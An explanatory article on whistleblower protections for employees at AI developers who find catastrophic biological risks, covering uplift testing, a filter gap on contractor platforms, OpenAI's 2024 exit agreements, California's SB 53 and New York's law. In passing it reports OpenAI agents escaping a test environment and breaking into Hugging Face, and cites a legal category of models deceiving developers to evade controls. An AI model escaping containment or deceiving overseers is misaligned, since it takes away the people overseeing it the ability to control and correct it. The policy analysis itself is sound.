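# Whistleblower channels for reporting catastrophic biological risks at AI developers

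## What insiders know about biological risk, and why they may stay silent

A whistleblower channel is a way for someone inside an organization to report danger or wrongdoing to a person who can act on it. At the companies that build the most capable AI models, one danger is that a model may give someone with bad intentions more ability to cause biological harm than they could get from textbooks, search engines or other sources. This extra ability is called biological uplift. Developers measure it before they release a model, and they build safeguards meant to stop the model from providing it. Employees and contractors do that work, so they are the first to learn that a measurement shows worrying uplift or that a safeguard does not work, and for a while they may be the only people who know.

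In September 2026 the broadcaster WDBO reported that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had found unnamed actors trying to use them for research that could have led to biological weapons.

### How developers measure uplift

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document released with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, describes the testing in some detail. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different filters. Fable is available to the public and its filters block risky biology, while Mythos has looser filters and is available to vetted organizations. Anthropic did much of the biological testing on an earlier "helpful-only" version, which lacked the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do.

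Biological and chemical defense specialists from inside and outside Anthropic worked through catastrophic scenarios with this version of the model, then graded how much it helped. Their uplift scale ran from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights that a world-leading expert might offer. Anthropic also uses uplift trials, which compare what people achieve with and without the model, and automated tests, in which software scores the model's answers on long tasks or exam questions.

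The biology specialists gave the model a median score of 2, meaning its help saves an expert meaningful time. On two long automated tasks it scored 0.81 and 0.87, just over the 0.80 that Anthropic had set in advance as notable. Of three chemistry specialists, two found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it a 0. Anthropic concedes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model has crossed even the lower of its two danger thresholds. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the company gathers a lot of data and then goes by "vibes". He thinks most of the resulting decisions are good, but he wants to know what score would have triggered the next threshold. An insider faces the same uncertainty. One alarming transcript may be the first sign of a real problem or just an outlier, and colleagues who read it differently are not necessarily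 covering anything up.

Anthropic treats its strongest models as having reached CB-1, the level at which they could significantly help people with basic technical training produce a known weapon. It does not treat them as having reached CB-2, the level at which they could replace the scarce experts needed for a novel weapon. Mowshowitz reported in November 2026 that this rating was unchanged for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had described the same decision on Mythos 5 in June as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". OpenAI put its ChatGPT agent in its "High" category for biology and chemistry in 2025 without definitive evidence that the model belonged there, and the news site TokenFeed reports that even its fast model, GPT-5.5 Instant, now has that rating.

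### Who sees the results

Anthropic runs most of its evaluations in-house and uses outside evaluators for some. The public gets the system card and a periodic risk report with certain passages removed. Selected outsiders can see a little more. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read five of the removed passages for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, but that review covered the February 2026 risk report's section on automated research, not the one on biology.

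Officials mostly see what companies choose to show them. In a 2026 follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered questions about a set of security incidents, including whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it beforehand. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. It listed testing before release among the areas where outsiders lack information and recommended whistleblower protection as one remedy.

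### What an insider might notice

A tester might see a dangerous result and then find it missing from the published report. The omission can be proper, since some findings should not be public. But an insider can sometimes tell whether a result was left out to protect the public or to spare the company embarrassment, and an outsider cannot. A documented dispute of this kind concerns a model's behavior, not biology. Before publishing its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, Anthropic gave a copy of its own model access to internal documents and asked whether the draft misrepresented or over-redacted anything. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the resulting review objected that Anthropic had removed one informative incident entirely when it could have published an abstract version. Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair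 but still left the incident out.

An insider might also know that a safeguard does not work. Anthropic disclosed one such case in a risk report and has since fixed the problem. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block biological weapons work did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the company's models. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the vendors that hired them did not screen them well enough for access to unfiltered models. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging. Anthropic later used another model to search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

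The gap probably did no harm, but its timing matters for whistleblowing. In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic published a risk report in which it rated the risk as very low (it has since revised that to low) without considering these platforms. An employee who had noticed the setting that month would have known something that no reader of the report could have found out and that was not in the company's own logs.

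Insiders may find it hard to tell whether a company has broken its own rules. Each large developer publishes a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and whether a release violates it can depend on the exact wording. Anthropic's system card allows the company to skip slow tests such as uplift trials for a model that does not push the frontier, so a missing test is not automatically a broken promise. Thresholds can also change. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's trigger for novel weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says its models may give significant uplift and still fall short of the new threshold. An employee who remembers the old wording could mistake this published rule change for a broken promise.

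The same is largely true when a company openly loosens a safeguard. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work (research that could serve good or bad ends). An employee may think the change reckless, but that is a disagreement about policy, and anyone outside the company can join it.

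Staff who handle a model's weights also know whether the developer's security practice matches its stated standard. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters. Google DeepMind has raised its security standard for misuse risks to address insider threats, among others, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. People can also gain unauthorized access to a model without stealing its weights. The Next Web describes how a few contractors obtained a key to Anthropic models outside their assigned work, one of which ran for about two weeks without biological filters. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

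### Where a warning can go

A tester who reports a worrying result as part of the job has already given a warning. This is duty speech, and most warnings probably start this way and go no further. If no one acts on the report, the tester faces the harder choice of whether to take the concern further.

An internal report goes to a manager, a safety or legal team, or the board. It keeps sensitive detail inside the company and can produce a fix within hours, but the person who receives it may have made the decision being reported. A report to an authority goes to a regulator, a prosecutor or another official with power over the company. This takes the matter out of the employer's control without making it public, provided the office can understand the report and store it safely. Public disclosure, through the press, an open letter or a public resignation, puts pressure on everybody at once but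 cannot be taken back. It doesn't have to reveal secrets. For example, WDBO reported that an Anthropic researcher had announced his resignation in September 2026 over concerns that the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly.

### The exit agreements of 2024

What AI employees may say became a public controversy in May 2024. Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had departing employees sign an agreement not to criticize the company for the rest of their lives (quoted in Willison, 2024). Even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) notes that the ban would have covered criticism based on facts already public.

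Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized in a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Leaked papers soon cast doubt on his claim that he had not known. Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed documents containing the equity terms. OpenAI promised not to enforce the terms.

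Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, had left that spring and refused to sign. Gantt, writing for the labor-law blog OnLabor, puts the equity at stake at about $1.7 million; *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts it at nearly $2 million. When Kokotajlo refused, he had little legal protection and did not know that the company would back down once the press took up the story.

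On June 4, 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees, and two had worked at Google DeepMind. All four who were still at OpenAI signed anonymously. The signers asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and to stop punishing it through people's equity. They wanted an anonymous process for reaching the board, regulators and an independent expert organization, and a culture in which staff could raise concerns openly as long as they protected trade secrets. Their most far-reaching request was that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. They accepted that people should not release such information unnecessarily, and should first raise concerns through an adequate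 anonymous process if one exists.

The accompanying press interviews contained few specifics. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found a single concrete complaint, from Kokotajlo, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that the agreements forbade the signers to say more. That explanation is plausible, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether a warning is vague because a contract prevents the signers from giving details or because they have none to give.

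Besides contracts, fear of retaliation can keep people quiet. Retaliation means dismissal, demotion, threats or other punishment for a report, and it is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Colleagues who watch a dispute like that can see that someone who objects may end up fired and accused of misconduct, even if they cannot know who is right.

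### Dangerous but legal

Whistleblower law bars employers from punishing people for making certain reports, called protected disclosures. Most American whistleblower laws cover only reports of legal violations. The signers of the 2024 letter saw that this protection would not help them, because no rule yet covered many of the risks they feared.

Bullock and Arnold give the example of a company whose routine safety test shows that its new model, with some manipulation, can plan devastating cyberattacks. Rivals have just released strong products, so the company adds safeguards that its employees think anyone could get around, misstates the test results in public and releases the model. It is highly uncertain whether the company has broken the law at this point, though after a disaster a prosecutor might find a broad criminal statute that fits. If the company fires an employee for confidentially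 reporting the real results to a government agency, it is doubtful that the employee has any legal remedy. The same reasoning applies if the test reveals a biological risk instead.

Laws that protect people who report a danger, whether or not it involves a legal violation, mostly cover people outside AI companies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public but applies only to government employees. Private-sector statutes tend to cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states, though not New York, protect only reports of legal violations. California's SB 53 has since filled part of the gap for some AI employees, and bills now before Congress would fill more of it.

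There is a good argument for protecting only a narrow category of reports. An employee who breaks confidentiality to report a danger rather than a crime is asking for protection based on a prediction, without a broken statute to cite. Bullock and Arnold accept that an overly broad law might let a disgruntled employee give technical secrets to a competitor under the pretext of a warning. They still favor covering serious and specific dangers, because law tends to lag behind new technology and the people who built a model are often the only ones who can see what it can do.

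### When the proof is also a hazard

Biology adds a problem that better employment law cannot fix, which is that spreading true information can itself cause harm. This risk is called an information hazard. Suppose a tenant discovers that the back door of an apartment building does not lock. A notice in the lobby would warn the neighbors, but it would also tell thieves which door to try. It is more sensible to call the landlord, who can check the door.

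An official who hears that a model gives dangerous biological help has no simple way to check. The official may lack access to the version without safeguards, and may not have the training to judge what it produces. An unsupported claim is easy to doubt, and adding a score does not help much when experts grading the same model can differ as widely as Anthropic's three chemists did. The natural way to convince a skeptic is to hand over the transcript, with the questions, the model's answers and the expert's notes on what would work, but if the warning is correct, that transcript contains the dangerous help.

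The evidence that makes a biological warning convincing may itself be dangerous, and more convincing evidence tends to be more dangerous. On Anthropic's scale, a 3 means "expert-level, operationally specific guidance". A transcript that earned a 3 would be far stronger proof than one that earned a 1, but it would also do far more harm if it leaked. The 2024 letter's last resort, going public with confidential information once other routes have failed, therefore suits a complaint about a rushed release much better than a transcript like this. But an insider who withholds the transcript has to ask a stranger to believe in the danger without seeing the proof, while the company can point to its own published rating.

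## Deciding whether a biological concern is protected in California

Before showing such evidence to anyone, an insider needs to know whether the employer could lawfully punish the disclosure. In California, that depends mostly on the Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Its transparency rules for AI developers begin at section 22757.10 of the Business and Professions Code, and its whistleblower protections are in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code.

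SB 53's whistleblower part covers two kinds of report. A danger report warns that the developer's activities could lead to a catastrophe, whether or not they break any law. A violation report accuses the developer of breaking SB 53's transparency rules. SB 53 protects only certain employees when they make a danger report, but an older and more general statute, the California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024), protects any employee who makes a violation report. To be protected, either kind of report has to go to a recipient the law recognizes, such as a manager or the state Attorney General.

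### Is the employer a frontier developer?

SB 53's whistleblower rules bind only frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations or have started a training run that they intend to take that far. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can exceed the threshold by training a smaller model further.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which companies these are, because the act creates no public register and the state does not appear to have published a list. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, identified only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers as of January 26, 2026. It counted only OpenAI as a large frontier developer, the class with more than $500 million in annual revenue and extra duties. The news outlet San Francisco Public Press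 had already described Anthropic as one of the large firms subject to the act. LawAI's count is now too old to rely on, because the leading developers have since released several generations of models. Anthropic and Google very probably qualify too.

The definition may also change. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of companies as a decision the state still has to make.

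Employees have better evidence than the public about whether their company is a frontier developer, and some know the size of its training runs. SB 53 also requires a frontier developer to tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by giving them a yearly written notice that each of them acknowledges. A displayed notice suggests that the company considers itself a frontier developer, and an individual notice suggests that it also considers the recipient a covered employee. The lack of a notice proves little, because the company may have neglected its duty.

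According to LawAI, these protections cover only people whose employment contract falls under California law, so a tester in the same company's London office has to seek protection elsewhere.

### Is the person a covered employee?

SB 53 defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." The Labor Code lists four such incidents:

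- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this leads to death, injury or property damage.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers an injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

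A staff member who tests models for biological uplift easily fits this definition. Catastrophic risk includes help with biological weapons, so the tester's job is to assess the risk of the second incident on the list. The people who build the biology filters manage the same risk, and those who investigate suspicious accounts address it. The definition depends on what someone is responsible for, so it should not matter whether their job title includes the word "safety".

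It is much less clear who else counts as a covered employee. Under the broad reading LawAI describes, anyone with some responsibility for information security is covered, because the list includes theft of model weights that damages property. Under the narrow reading, only the safety team is covered, or only its members who work on catastrophic risk. LawAI thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way are probably covered, but that a court may have to decide.

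Contractors are mostly unprotected because the Labor Code covers employees. LawAI says one could argue that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract is really an employee. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, agree that a good lawyer could make the case for certain contractors. They also note that legislators cut protection for outside evaluation organizations at the last minute. An evaluator can therefore find a serious biological result and have no right under SB 53 to report it outside the company that commissioned the test.

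SB 53 probably protects a tester's routine report of a dangerous result, but its whistleblower section does not say so explicitly. Section 1102.5, by contrast, states that a report is protected whether or not making it is part of the employee's job. An employer could therefore argue that SB 53 protects testers only when they go beyond their routine work. However, SB 53 protects reports to a person with authority over the covered employee, and it covers danger reports only from employees whose job is to deal with these risks. If their ordinary warnings to their managers did not count, the protection for reports to managers would cover very little. A tester who wants to be safe can still put the concern in a separate message that describes it as a danger to the public.

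### How sure does the employee have to be?

The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a danger or a violation. LawAI describes this standard, which California already used, as generally friendly to whistleblowers. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) argues that SB 53 nevertheless requires more than usual, because whistleblowers would have to show that the risk is foreseeable and material. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told the Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball".

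An employee must have reasonable cause to believe in a danger that meets the definition, but does not have to prove that the danger exists. Suppose a tester has graded the model's answers, asked a second specialist to look at them and checked how much of the content is available elsewhere. The tester would have reasonable cause even if a later investigation found the answers less useful than they looked. Someone who only heard about the answers over lunch probably would not.

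Disagreement among experts makes it harder to judge whether a tester's concern is reasonable. Anthropic's three chemistry specialists split two to one over the same model, and an employer could use such a split to call a worried tester unreasonable. But competent people can reasonably reach different conclusions from the same transcript, so a colleague's lower score should not defeat the claim by itself.

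### What makes a biological danger catastrophic?

A danger report must concern a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. For biology, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work will materially contribute to mass harm in a single incident because a model gives "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a biological weapon. Nearly every phrase in that definition could be disputed.

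SB 53 does not define **"expert-level assistance."** The phrase most naturally means help as good as an expert would give, whoever receives it. On that reading, a model would qualify if it coached a beginner through work that normally takes a specialist, or if it solved a problem for a trained biologist. A company might point to its own grading instead. Anthropic's scale, for instance, uses "expert-level" for a score of 3, and its biology specialists gave a median score of 2. But the Legislature did not adopt that scale, and individual answers can score above the median. The law covers assistance with either creating or releasing a weapon, so the employee does not have to show both.

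**Publicly available information.** The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could already get "in a substantially similar form" without using a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). Developers measure uplift in a similar way. A model that repeats a textbook passage creates no catastrophic risk in the legal sense. The case is harder when a model gathers scattered facts, puts them in order and corrects the user's mistakes. The company could argue that every fact was already in print. The employee could answer that nobody had published them in a similar form, and that advice fitted to one person's failed attempt rarely has a published equivalent. The employee's argument seems stronger, but no decision has settled the question. The exclusion does not support the common defense that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer, because a chatbot's output does not count as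 a public source.

The risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An employee could easily have reasonable cause to expect that many victims from a disease that spreads from person to person, but might not from a weapon suited to attacking a few chosen people. LawAI objects that the threshold is unprecedented and that the wording seems to exclude a risk of 49 deaths. The property test may matter for an attack on crops or livestock, which could destroy a great deal of property without injuring anyone. Medical bills and lost working days are harder to count as property damage, and SB 53 expressly excludes a fall in the value of equity.

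**A single incident.** LawAI gives the example of a model that threatens hundreds of lives through separate channels and at different times. This might not count as a catastrophic risk, because the deaths would not arise from one incident. One release of a pathogen that infected people over several months would presumably still be a single incident. Ten small attacks by people acting independently, all with help from the same model, might be ten incidents, even if one bad safeguard made them all possible.

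The danger must be **"specific and substantial."** A report that a named safeguard fails on a named model is specific, while a general belief that AI companies are moving too fast is not. For example, an employee who had noticed that Anthropic's biology filters did not run on the contractor platforms could have pointed to a particular failure. It is harder to say whether the danger was substantial. The gap probably did no harm, but the employee's belief has to be judged by what was known at the time, before anyone had searched the conversations.

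The Labor Code covers risks from any foundation model that a frontier developer makes, while the transparency rules cover only the largest ones. A danger report can therefore be about a small model that needs no transparency report. But a foundation model must be trained on broad data and designed for general use, so a specialized tool that handles only biological data may fall outside the definition, however dangerous it is.

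SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity. Luskin compares such activity to the atomic bomb tests in Nevada, which were lawful but still injured people. An employee worried about a federal agency's lawful use of a model could not make a protected danger report about it under SB 53.

### Has the company broken the law?

Employees who fall outside the covered group, or who doubt that a danger is large enough, can instead rely on section 1102.5. It protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a breach of a state or federal statute or regulation, regardless of the number of possible victims. Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, expressly preserves this right for employees outside the covered group.

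The most useful rule for a biological concern is SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It applies to every frontier developer, although the act sets penalties only for large ones. Suppose a company announces that its filters reliably block biological weapons work, and an engineer knows that the company's tests showed the opposite. The engineer can report the statement without showing that anyone could build a weapon. The ban does not cover statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

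Large frontier developers have further duties they could violate. They must follow their own frontier AI frameworks and, within 30 days of materially changing one, publish the new version and a justification. An employee who remembers a stricter rule can therefore check whether the company published the change. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results.

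Violation reports have a serious gap because, as Ganz and Koch note, a developer has no duty to report the specifics of a risk, to update its assessment when it discovers a new one, or to act on a risk before it causes harm. If a tester finds a dangerous capability a month after release and the company says nothing about it, the silence may be legal. A covered employee can still make a danger report, but other employees may have no legally protected way to report the concern.

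Section 1102.5 also does not stop an employer from acting against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secrets. SB 53's whistleblower section has no such exception. Someone who relies on section 1102.5 alone therefore has an extra reason to describe a problem without handing over the underlying files.

Luskin points out that California courts already recognize claims outside both statutes, for wrongful discharge when a firing violates public policy. She argues that AI employees can bring these claims without meeting SB 53's thresholds, but adds that SB 53 does not make clear whether the other remedies it preserves include such claims.

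### Four invented cases

In each of these cases the employer is a large frontier developer in California, and the person reports to a manager or the Attorney General.

| Person and discovery | Does the law protect a danger report? | Does the law protect a violation report? |
|---|---|---|
| A biosecurity tester on staff finds that a model gives expert-level help and that the filters do not stop it. | Very likely. Assessing this risk is the tester's job. | Yes, if the tester reasonably believes that the company has made a false statement about it. |
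| The same tester, working as an independent contractor, finds the same thing. | Probably not, unless a court decides that the tester is really an employee. | Probably not, for the same reason. A worker placed by a staffing agency has a better argument. |
| An engineer outside the safety team finds that a setting has switched off the biology filters on an internal platform. | Only on a broad reading of "covered employee". | Yes, if the engineer reasonably believes that the lapse breaks the framework or makes a public statement misleading. |
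| An employee finds that a transparency report leaves out a worrying biological result. | Only if the employee is a covered employee and the result itself reveals a large enough danger. | Yes, if the employee reasonably believes that the omission breaks the summary rule or misleads readers. |

The first two people know the same thing, and only their contracts differ. The contractor's position improves a little if a staffing agency is involved, because section 1102.5 extends the word "employer" to a "client employer", a business that gets its workers through a labor contractor. An agency's employee could therefore argue that section 1102.5 bars the AI company from retaliating against them for reporting a violation, but a freelancer could not. Because developers give so much model testing to outside workers, this leaves many people with little protection.

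The engineer should find out what the company has said in public. If its framework promises filters on every platform, the broken setting may be a violation, and it no longer matters whether the engineer is a covered employee. The good-faith exception may apply if the company did not know about the setting when it described its filters. If the company repeats the description after the engineer has told a manager, it will find it much harder to claim good faith. An internal warning can therefore strengthen a later violation report, even if nobody acts on it.

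An omitted result is the hardest case because the company may have a lawful reason for leaving it out. SB 53 requires summaries, so a company need not publish every score. It may also make redactions necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. It must then describe and explain any redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original text for five years. An unexplained gap is therefore suspicious but does not prove a violation. The employee should ask whether the published text would mislead a careful reader. It probably would if the company reported that testers found no serious uplift when one of them did, but a company that discloses serious uplift and leaves out only the transcript has probably done the right thing.

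### How the Legislature narrowed the protection

The bill was originally broader in most of the respects described here. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, describes a version that protected any employee who reported a "critical risk" from a company that had spent at least $100 million on computing to train a model. That version was narrower in one respect, because it required a risk to more than 100 people, twice the final number. But according to the committee, the definition covered the creation and release of a biological weapon, and the analysis doesn't mention a requirement for expert-level assistance or a single incident.

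In July 2025, State Senator Scott Wiener added the transparency rules to his bill, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. These rules created the duties that violation reports now depend on. According to the Public Press, early drafts also protected contractors, board members and corporate officers. Amendments made between September 2 and 5, shortly before the final vote, limited the new protection to covered employees, although the expert report that Newsom had requested recommended protecting contractors and third parties too.

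Wiener told the Public Press that he could not recall the reasons for the late changes, and his office would not say who had taken part in them. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies had worried about trade secrets and bad publicity. He thought that protecting too many people would lead more of them to misuse the protection. The concern is reasonable in biology, where a leak can cause harm beyond embarrassing a company. But SB 53 does not protect leaks to the public, so excluding contractors who want to write to the Attorney General does little to prevent such leaks.

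The Public Press compared the final law with federal whistleblower laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railroads, and concluded that SB 53 protects fewer people in narrower circumstances. It also reported that, apart from predicted catastrophes, SB 53 protects safety warnings only after someone has died or been injured. That criticism seems to confuse two parts of the law. The list of critical safety incidents mostly involves harm that has already happened, but the whistleblower section uses that list to define which employees are covered. Those employees may report a danger, which comes before any harm. Wiener told the Public Press he thought the law protected warnings both before and after harm occurs, and the text supports him for catastrophic risks.

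Luskin's criticism is more persuasive. She argues that companies will interpret every vague phrase as narrowly as possible, making lawsuits slow and expensive. An employee who would win after three years in court may well keep quiet instead.

Supporters of a broad reading can point to the act's instruction that courts construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, which include warning the public about serious risks. Ganz and Koch think the state could make up for much of what the text lacks through how it interprets and carries out the law. The best argument against a broad reading is that the Legislature replaced a draft that protected every employee, so a court may be reluctant to define "covered employee" so broadly that the change has no effect. Courts seem most likely to adopt a middle position that includes anyone with a real safety or security duty but not someone who merely happens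 to notice a problem. That would cover most of the staff who see biological test results, but it would remain unclear whether the engineer in the third case is covered.

### What courts and agencies have decided so far

No court or agency appears to have interpreted "covered employee" or "expert-level assistance" yet. The closest thing to an official interpretation is the state's response to a hacking incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Under the transparency rules, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, which probably explains the decision. The decision suggests that officials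 will apply the act's numbers and conditions literally. But it concerned a company's duty to report an incident, and an employee does not have to wait until someone is hurt to warn of a danger.

California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the attack in November. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws instead of SB 53, so the case may never test the act's definitions.

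The surrounding rules are changing quickly. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state in August to require monitoring of models during development. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (CalMatters, 2026) reports that Newsom ordered state agencies to develop the plans in September. In November, his office announced further steps toward mandatory standards. An executive order cannot amend the Labor Code, so the definitions will stay the same until the Legislature changes them. In January 2027, the Attorney General must begin publishing an annual summary of covered employees' reports. The summary may give the first indication of how many people use the law, but it probably won't show who tried and failed to qualify.

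### New York's broader standard

The same tester would face a much simpler question in New York. The state passed its own frontier AI law in December 2025 and, as the Public Press reports, left whistleblower protection to an existing statute. Section 740 of the New York Labor Law, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* (2022), protects employees who reasonably believe that an employer's activity breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety".

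New York sets no minimum number of victims, does not require a single incident, and makes no exception for public information. LawAI notes that a risk of significant harm to even one person can be enough. The employer does not have to be a frontier developer. "Employee" includes former employees and individual independent contractors, and the protection applies whether or not the report is part of the person's job. Both the contractor and the engineer from the invented cases would therefore have a good claim in New York without arguing over their roles. The result missing from the transparency report would matter mainly for the danger it reveals.

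SB 53 is more generous than New York's law in one respect, in letting a covered employee go to the Attorney General without telling the employer first. A New York employee who wants protection for a report to a public body must usually make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor first and give the employer a reasonable chance to correct the problem. The employee can skip this step if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious, or the employee has reason to believe that the supervisor would conceal the evidence or already knows and will not act.

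## Choosing where to report

SB 53 protects covered employees equally whether they first report a danger to a manager, the Attorney General or a federal agency. The choice therefore depends on whether the recipient can understand the report and make the company act, and on how many people will end up reading it.

| Recipient | Who has legal protection for using it | Can the reporter stay anonymous? | What must the recipient do next? | What can it compel? | Likely readers |
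|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager, or colleague with authority to investigate | Covered employees for dangers, any employee for violations | No | Nothing specific | Whatever the person's rank allows | One person, then a small group |
| Anonymous process at a large developer | The same, with some gaps | Yes, but the company may guess | Send monthly updates, share reports with officers and directors quarterly | An internal inquiry or fix | Investigators, officers and directors |
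| California Attorney General | Covered employees for dangers, any employee for violations | Possibly | Refer hotline calls to the right authority | Documents, by subpoena, and penalties, through a court | The office and any agency it brings in |
| Federal agency | The same | Depends on the agency | Usually nothing specific | Depends on the agency | Agency staff, perhaps several agencies |
| Member of Congress | Uncertain | If the office agrees | Nothing | Nothing alone, but committees can issue subpoenas | Staff, and possibly the public |
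| Lawyer or support group | Not on SB 53's list | Yes, toward everyone else | A lawyer must keep a client's confidences | Nothing | Very few |
| Press or public | Nobody, under SB 53 | Sometimes | Nothing | Nothing, though pressure can work | Anyone |

### A manager or colleague

A manager often already has access to the evidence, so a tester can point to a result on the company's own system and the manager can read it there without anyone copying it. An outside recipient can't check a biological claim as quickly or with as little risk of a leak.

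SB 53 protects an internal danger report only if the reporter makes it to someone with authority over them, or to another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. Section 1102.5 is a little looser for violation reports, because the colleague with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem can be any employee, not just a covered one.

Neither statute sets a deadline for the manager or specifies what to do with the warning. The reporter should put the warning in writing, even if a conversation comes first, since a company can later deny that the conversation took place. In the note, the reporter only has to identify the test and explain why the result is alarming, and does not need to repeat the model's answers.

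### The anonymous process at large developers

SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to run "a reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can anonymously report dangers or violations. The developer must update the reporter every month on its investigation and any actions taken in response, which requires some form of two-way mailbox when the reporter is anonymous. Smaller frontier developers don't have to provide such a process.

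At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses one of them of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person. This requirement makes it harder for a middle manager to bury a warning, but a report filed just after one quarterly round could wait almost three months for the next, and the company could release the model in the meantime. A transcript pasted into the reporting form could also end up in the board's papers. Directors need to know that a safeguard has failed and how serious the failure is, but almost none of them need the transcript.

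Luskin, otherwise a critic of the act, agrees with its premise that employees need a secure channel. LawAI objects that the act doesn't define a "reasonable" process. A company could have the process run by its in-house lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or by an executive whose own decision is in question. LawAI thinks any employee who uses the process to report a violation should have protection under section 1102.5, but it is unclear whether companies will let employees outside the covered group use it.

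Anonymity may not last long either. The act does not expressly forbid a company from trying to identify the reporter, and LawAI expects that companies will often be able to do so, especially if only covered employees can use the process. In biology the group of possible reporters may be tiny, for example if the report describes a test result that only six people saw.

An employee may use the anonymous process if they believe "in good faith" that the information indicates a danger or a violation. SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" this, a stricter standard that a rumor probably does not meet. An employee who hears secondhand that a model gave alarming help, sincerely believes it and reports it anonymously has used the process properly, but may have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and fires them.

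The low standard for the mailbox may be meant to let a company hear about weak signals that turn out to matter, and the higher one for lawsuits to discourage careless accusations. But an employee could read "good faith" on the reporting form and assume that good faith is enough to protect them. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends protecting whatever the whistleblower reasonably believes, which is close to SB 53's higher standard. A company could keep its form from misleading employees by promising in its own policy not to punish any report made in good faith. Until it does, an employee with weak evidence should look for firsthand support before filing, or have a lawyer judge whether the evidence is enough.

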